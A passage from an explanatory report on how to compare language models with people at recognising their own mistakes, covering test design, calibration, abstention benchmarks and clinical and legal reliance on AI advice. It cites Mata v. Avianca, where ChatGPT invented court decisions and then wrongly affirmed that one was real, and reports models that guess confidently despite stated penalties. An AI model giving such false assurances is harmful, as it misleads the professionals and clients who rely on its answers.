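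A difference in how often people and models abstain may therefore reflect past rewards more than a difference in ability. Testing a model before and after its assistant training would show how much that stage contributes. But companies seldom release the earlier version of their best models, and that version often follows instructions poorly, which could itself make it fail a test. For people, researchers could recruit students from schools whose tests do and don't offer a "don't know" option, but those schools may differ in other ways.

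### Participants and repeated runs

A model can be better than the public at judging its own knowledge but worse than specialists, so a "human baseline" needs a description of the humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting the percentage of them whom an AI system outperforms. This is more informative than a comparison with the average, because people vary a great deal. But it doesn't show how a model compares with a hospital's doctors. Testing a second group, made up of specialists, would show that but would be much more expensive.

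Repeated runs of one model vary much less than a group of people, as they did in the studies by Cash and colleagues, and they do little to make up for a short test. If a model answers Q questions R times each, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(u / Q + v / (Q × R))

where u is the variance in its chance of success from question to question, and v is the average variance between runs on the same question. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and its chance of success varies between questions with a standard deviation of 40 points. Then u is 0.16 and v is 0.09. With 30 questions and one run, the standard error is 9.1 points. A hundred runs reduce it only to 7.3. Using the same 3,000 answers for 3,000 different questions would reduce it to 0.9.

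Researchers should therefore spend most of their budget on new questions and use a few repeated runs to measure random variation. They also need to combine answers in the same way for models and people, as Metaculus did with its two teams. SQuAD 2.0, by contrast, compared a single model with a panel of people.

### Standards for human baselines

Some of these problems would be easier to spot if researchers described their human tests fully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. The standard also asks what resources participants could use and how the human test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. If Yin and colleagues had reported all this,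 readers might know whether the SelfAware volunteers saw the same mix of questions as the models.

Burnell and colleagues propose rules for the tests themselves, not only for how results are reported. People and AI systems should get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. The questions should vary in format and be kept private so that developers can't train on them. An independent party should check the questions and the results. Testers should also estimate how much scores vary between runs.

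*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists metacognition among the abilities for which good tests are scarce. It announced a competition in March 2026, run with the data science platform Kaggle, to fill such gaps. The competition had $200,000 in prizes and a separate category for metacognition. The plan was to have a representative sample of people do the same tasks, but the announcement contains no human results.

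One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether models that express uncertainty also abstain. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a company press release, describes tests of eight leading models on mathematics, logic and factual questions, and mentions no human participants. Five people tested the winning entry that zxsimon helped to write and found its games trivial, but that entry measured planning and related skills. The competition has thus produced new tests of metacognition, but no human baseline for them is known so far.

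### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired participant may skip the instructions and guess at questions she could have recognised as beyond her. Similarly, a model may guess because the prompt looks like an exam. In AbstentionBench, a prompt that described when to abstain made models abstain more often, so their results without it had understated what they could do.

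One bad score is weak evidence that a person or model lacks an ability. Zxsimon argues that any test score depends on both a model's capability and how well the prompt brings it out, and suggests testing with many prompts to estimate the best the model can do. People should get the same chance to do their best, since clearer instructions, more practice or more time might also improve their scores.

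The usual reply is that users experience only performance, so a person who receives a wrong answer is no better off if the chatbot could have recognised its mistake under a better prompt. Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and say that tests of ability are no substitute for testing a system in the work it will perform.

Which result matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who says that models cannot recognise their own ignorance has to show that they fail even under favourable conditions. Someone choosing a chatbot needs to know how it behaves with ordinary prompts. One test can serve both purposes if it includes an ordinary prompt and one with detailed advice, as long as the human participants get the same two versions.

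### A design for a fair test

A fair test could use 3,000 new factual questions, 500 in each of six subjects. The question writers would not consult a model, and the researchers would keep every question whose answer an independent checker confirmed. A representative sample of 300 adults would each answer 60 questions drawn at random from all six subjects. Fifty specialists in each subject would each answer 60 questions from their own field. Every question would get about 12 human answers, six of them from specialists.

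The models would come from several companies and include some small ones, so that people of different abilities could be compared with models of similar accuracy. Each model would answer the same sets of 60 questions as the people, in the same order, in conversations that kept the earlier questions and replies. Neither the people nor the models would have search tools or be given the right answers during the test, and the people would be supervised.

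Respondents would give a best guess for each of the 60 questions. For 30 questions, they would also state the probability that their guess was right, scored by the Brier rule. For the other 30, they would either submit the guess, for 1 point if right and −3 if wrong, or withhold it for 0. Submitting raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Using different questions for the two tasks prevents a stated probability from influencing the decision to submit, and half the respondents would do the second task first. People would receive lottery tickets according to their points. Half of the people would also read a page of advice about when to withhold a guess, and each model would do the test both with and without that page.

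Because everyone has to guess, the researchers could compare how often people and models withheld wrong guesses and how often they withheld right ones, as Sung and colleagues did with buzzes. If one side withheld more of both, it might only be more cautious. The researchers would then need to compare AUROC between people and models of similar accuracy on the same questions.

Researchers could also test whether people or models know anything about themselves in particular. They could predict whether a respondent will answer a question correctly from how other people, or other models, did on it, then check whether adding the respondent's own confidence improves the prediction.

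If each group has 150 representative adults and each person makes about 15 wrong guesses in the withholding task, the average share withheld should be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, assuming people's true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. At a minute per question, the test would take 600 hours of people's time, half of it from specialists. If the researchers published the questions, they would need new ones for each later round, since developers could train their models on the answers.

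## What a gap means for high-stakes use

Even if a fair test found that professionals in some field recognise their own mistakes much more often than a language model does, the professionals would not necessarily be safer, because the harm also depends on how many mistakes each makes.

### Errors without a warning

In an invented example, a model and a professional each handle the same 1,000 cases. The model gets 100 wrong and flags 30% of those answers as doubtful, leaving 70 errors unflagged. The professional gets 250 wrong and flags 70% of them, leaving 75 unflagged. She recognises a much larger share of her mistakes, but slightly more go unflagged because she makes more of them.

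If e is the share of answers that are wrong and r is the share of wrong answers that the respondent flags, the share of cases ending in an unflagged error is

e × (1 − r)

which is 7% for the model and 7.5% for the professional. The model's lead is fragile. If it met harder cases, got 150 wrong and still flagged 30% of them, it would let through 105 errors.

Flags on right answers matter too, because someone has to look at them. Suppose the model needlessly flags 5% of its right answers and the professional flags 20% of hers:

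| | Model | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 30 | 175 |
| Right answers flagged | 45 | 150 |
| All flags | 75 | 325 |
| Unflagged errors | 70 | 75 |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 7.6% | 11.1% |

At ten minutes per flag, a reviewer would spend about 12 hours on the model's flags and 54 on the professional's.

The 30% in this example is not far from measured rates. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked to. At those rates, a model that was wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases would hedge about 25 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so about four in five hedges would be needless. In the study, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, because the models made mistakes much more often than one time in ten.

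### Severity, shared errors and the reviewer

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If 10 of the model's 70 unflagged errors are dangerous, compared with 2 of the professional's 75, and a dangerous error does as much harm as 20 minor ones, then the model's errors do as much harm as 260 minor ones and the professional's as much as 113.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model gave advice on preventive antibiotics for surgery. The model had the relevant guideline, but its advice still carried clinically significant risks in 2 of 20 simulated cases. Its errors included leaving out a drug the patient needed and failing to repeat a dose. Twenty cases are far too few to estimate how often this would happen in a hospital.

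A model's errors can also repeat at every site that uses it. If 200 hospitals each see one patient with the same rare problem, and each hospital's doctor independently has a 25% chance of getting it wrong, about 50 patients will get the wrong treatment, and rarely more than 62. If one model advises all 200 hospitals, gives the same answer everywhere and has a 10% chance of being wrong, the average is only 20 patients, but there is a 10% chance that all 200 get the wrong treatment and a 90% chance that none do. However, the developer of a shared model can correct the mistake everywhere once somebody notices it.

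Whether anyone notices an unflagged error depends on the reviewer. Suppose a colleague reads all the unflagged answers and catches half of the professional's errors but only a fifth of the model's. About 38 of the professional's errors would remain, compared with 56 of the model's, even though the model had fewer unflagged errors to begin with. This difference in catch rates is plausible because readers tend to overestimate models.

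### Testing at the threshold

Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Under the rule for abstaining, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 90%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that scoring a model by such a rule gives it an incentive to abstain but does not ensure that it can estimate that chance accurately.

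An average calibration score doesn't establish that either. In this invented example, models C and D each state 50% confidence on 800 cases and 95% on another 200:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Right when it states 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Right when it states 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Calibration error | 2 points | 12 points |
| Total score above the 90% threshold | −100 | +100 |

A right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores −9. C looks much better calibrated than D, but its one fault affects the answers that people would act on. C would score higher by abstaining on all 1,000 cases. D is underconfident about answers it would withhold anyway, so its larger calibration error does no harm here.

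Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that a model which was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

A hospital that wants to use a model at this threshold therefore has to check a fair number of the answers above it. Thirty right answers in a row are only modest evidence, because a model that was right 90% of the time would manage that about once in 24 attempts. With 200 answers, of which 95% were right, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way. If the model answered only a fifth of its cases, collecting 200 answers would take 1,000 cases.

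The test cases should be the hospital's own. Barone and colleagues warn that performance can change with the mix of patients, the completeness of records, local procedures and the model's configuration, so an update may require a new test. The subject also matters, because in all four of the small models that Cacioli studied, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. An average over all subjects would hide this difference.

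Telling a model the cost of an error may not be enough to make it abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering at penalties of 10 or more, even when their stated confidence was low enough that they should have abstained. Explicitly instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Kalai and colleagues, however, found that leading models abstained more as the penalty rose, though not enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites other research in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

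A simple workaround is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence rating, then have an ordinary program withhold every answer rated below a cutoff. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that applying a cutoff afterwards improved the scores of the models that had kept answering. A user who wants answers that are right nine times in ten can set the cutoff at 97% instead of 90% if local testing shows that answers rated 97% are right that often. In Cacioli's study, the models with the most informative confidence gained the most accuracy from withholding doubtful answers, while a model's overall accuracy did not predict the gain.

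### Error rates at equal coverage

A model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions. Suppose a model abstains on 400 of 1,000 cases and is wrong on 3% of the rest, while a doctor abstains on 100 and is wrong on 8% of the rest. The model's error rate may be lower only because it abstained on the hard cases, leaving them for someone else to decide.

To compare them fairly, researchers can have both give a best answer and a confidence rating for every case. They then rank each side's answers from most to least confident and compare the same number of answers from the top of each list. The results might be:

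| | Model's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 600 most confident answers | 18 (3%) | 30 (5%) |
| 900 most confident answers | 90 (10%) | 72 (8%) |

Here the model is better for a clinic that can send 400 patients to a specialist, and the doctor is better for one that can send only 100. Some researchers summarise the results for every level of coverage in one number, but that number includes levels no clinic would use, much as an average calibration score includes answers nobody would act on.

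Kalai and colleagues provide a real example with two small OpenAI models. They asked each the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, once in the ordinary way and once with an instruction to always make a best guess:

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary prompt** | | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.8% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 20.6% | 76.8% | 79% |
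| **Told to guess** | | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.5% | 21.8% | 76.7% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 99.6% | 20.2% | 79.3% | 80% |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini seems much more reliable than the other model. The difference almost disappears when both answer nearly the same share of questions, so they know about the same amount. But GPT-5-mini also chose well when to abstain. For every 100 questions, abstaining lost it about 6 right answers and avoided about 56 wrong ones. It would still be useless where a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, because more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

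Comparing systems at equal coverage doesn't measure what happens to the cases they refer. Barone and colleagues recommend measuring the delays and extra work that referrals cause, as well as the errors among answered cases. Referred cases will also be harder than average, so the specialist's usual error rate will be too low an estimate for them.

### Stating the penalty in ordinary tests

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests to see whether they reward guessing, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements.

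They propose adding the scoring rule to each question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and would state the matching penalty for mistakes. They want this in established tests, such as those for programming, as well as in special hallucination tests, which developers can ignore. Researchers would then compare accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. A model that follows the instructions should abstain more as the threshold rises, and at least 90% of its answers at the 90% threshold should be right.

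The 2026 paper shows how the scoring rule can discourage a useful safeguard, which is to have a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. This helped all four leading models when the prompt stated a penalty. On the ordinary test, however, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, acknowledge limits to the proposal. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so good results on tests that state a penalty for errors may not carry over to ordinary use. The scoring also treats all mistakes alike, though they note that getting a lift's capacity limit wrong is worse than making up what an acronym stands for. They consider it impractical for general tests to reflect the real harm of each error. A hospital or law firm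 can do this more easily, because it knows how harmful its errors are and can write the instructions itself. *UtilityBench* (2026) also stresses that people must specify how good or bad each outcome would be before they can turn confidence into a decision.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

The latest results for leading models come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law and health. It is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test's index adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. *Beyond Confidence* reproduces the prompt, which tells models that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

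When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero. After the releases of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The published accuracy figures make it possible to work out the share of wrong answers for two models:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
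| GPT-5.5 (earlier in 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |

Claude Fable 5.1 still gave a wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it did not get right. GPT-6 Astra was probably more cautious. It was not among the top three for accuracy, so it got at most about 65% of the questions right. Given its index of 44, it was therefore wrong on at most about 21%.

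Part of the improvement comes from knowing more rather than from better judgement about when to abstain. Earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with an index of 33. By the same reasoning, the Artificial Analysis figures from that time imply that it was wrong on no more than about 23% of the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored ten points higher because it gave more right answers, with about as many wrong answers or slightly more.

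Claude Fable 5.1 was right on about 74% of the questions it attempted, well short of the 90% needed to break even when a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. The test instructions did not include such a penalty, and the model might have abstained more if they had. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) also filtered its questions to be difficult for leading models and gave the models no search tools. A hospital therefore can't use these error rates to predict how often a model would be wrong about its patients.

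*Jais 3* (2026), a developer's report on its own family of models built mainly for Arabic, compares them with other models on a revised version of SimpleQA. Two of the three leading models in the comparison guessed on almost every question they could not answer correctly, while the Jais models usually abstained. But a low rate of wrong answers is not enough by itself, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. The lowest rate on AA-Omniscience belongs to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, for which only 1% of the responses that were not right were wrong answers.

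Neither AA-Omniscience nor the tests by Kalai and colleagues has a human baseline. A lawyer answering the legal questions from memory might leave most of them blank, or might guess. The figures show that leading models still guess too much for work where errors can do serious harm, but not whether professionals would guess less.

### When a person has to catch the error

Liu and colleagues say that a model used in a clinic should answer "I don't know", and the case should go to a clinician, when evidence conflicts, information is missing or a question is outside the system's scope. This protects patients only if the model recognises such cases and clinicians can spot bad advice that comes without a warning.

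Barone and colleagues call the aim calibrated reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. They propose measuring it by recording a clinician's decision before and after the advice. Overreliance means starting with an acceptable plan, accepting bad advice and ending with an unacceptable plan. Underreliance means starting with an unacceptable plan, ignoring a correction that would have helped and finding no other acceptable plan. Cases where the clinician and the model make the same mistake need to be counted separately, because the clinician's decision doesn't change and the advice may seem to have done no harm.

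Two of the randomised trials in their review show why such detail is needed. In one, 50 physicians worked on written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). In the other, 92 physicians chose treatments and next steps for five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. An average gain of 2 points could mean the advice improved a few decisions and harmed none, or improved many and harmed almost as many.

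A study of actual surgical patients comes closer to testing referral. A hospital tool read patients' records and recommended which of them needed a second physician to share their care. By the treating physicians' judgement, it identified 94% of the patients who needed this and correctly left out 74% of those who did not. But the physicians gave feedback on only 1,077 of the 6,193 cases, and they had seen the tool's recommendation before judging. The tool also selected patients by their medical need, not by its uncertainty about its own answers.

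Barone and colleagues suggest sending a case to a designated clinician when a disagreement with the model could change the treatment and checking the sources does not resolve it. They have not tested this procedure. They also warn that checking every generated sentence may be unworkable in a busy hospital, and that asking the same model to reconsider is not an independent second opinion.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) shows the danger of relying on a model to check its own answers. A federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had replied that it was. A search of a legal database would have exposed the error. Medicine often has no equivalent check, because a wrong diagnosis may look reasonable until the patient gets worse.

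Existing law relies heavily on the human reviewer. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy. Providers will also have to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Neither law requires a system to recognise a minimum share of its own errors. A model that is wrong on 100 cases in 1,000 has the same accuracy whether it flags 30 of those errors or none.

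### What to require before relying on a model

One possible rule is that a model must recognise its limits as well as the professionals whose work it would do. The best argument for this is that a model's accuracy can fall without warning when new cases differ from those it was tested on. A model that recognises unfamiliar cases offers some protection against problems nobody tested for. We also expect doctors and lawyers to refer cases beyond their competence, and it seems reasonable to expect the same of a model.

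But this rule could exclude the safer option. A model that made 10 errors in 1,000 cases and flagged 3 of them would leave 7 unflagged, compared with the professional's 75. It would still fail the rule because it flagged 30% of its errors and she flagged 70%. The rule also depends on a human standard, and physicians' confidence can be badly wrong on hard cases.

Another approach is to judge the model, the rule for referring cases and the human reviewer together. Barone and colleagues favour comparing final decisions with and without the model's advice. This measures what matters to the patient, including the effects of needless flags, delays and errors that reviewers miss. It can also show that a mediocre model is useful because its mistakes differ from the doctor's.

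The result applies to only one system in one place, and a new version of the model or a busier group of reviewers could change it. Trials also tend to be too small to detect rare disasters, and Barone and colleagues stress that seeing none does not establish safety. A hospital that gets feedback on only 17% of its cases, as in the surgical study, would struggle to notice if performance declined.

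A stricter rule would forbid a model to act without human review wherever it doesn't reliably abstain when it should. Without a reviewer, every error the model fails to flag reaches the patient or client. The case for this rule is strong at present, because when errors were heavily penalized, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did worse than if they had abstained on every question.

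But those were obscure factual questions, and a model may be much more accurate on a narrow, routine task. Without an unsupervised model, people may also face a long wait or get no help at all. Barone and colleagues describe a trial in which 300 patients recovering from orthopaedic surgery could message either a GPT-4 system or their physicians as usual. Patients with the GPT-4 system had better early physical recovery, but there was no significant difference at six months. The system's answers were less accurate than the physicians', and the trial did not establish that it could safely recognise complications. The trial therefore gives more support for letting such a system answer routine questions than for letting it decide whether a painful, swollen leg needs urgent care.

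Testing the whole system is the best way to decide, because only that test counts the errors that affect people. Until someone has run it for a particular use, banning unsupervised decisions is a sensible default where mistakes are severe or hard to reverse. It is harder to justify requiring a model to match professionals at self-assessment before it can be used. Developers should still report how many errors their models flag, because a hospital can't decide how much human review it needs without knowing how many errors will go unflagged.
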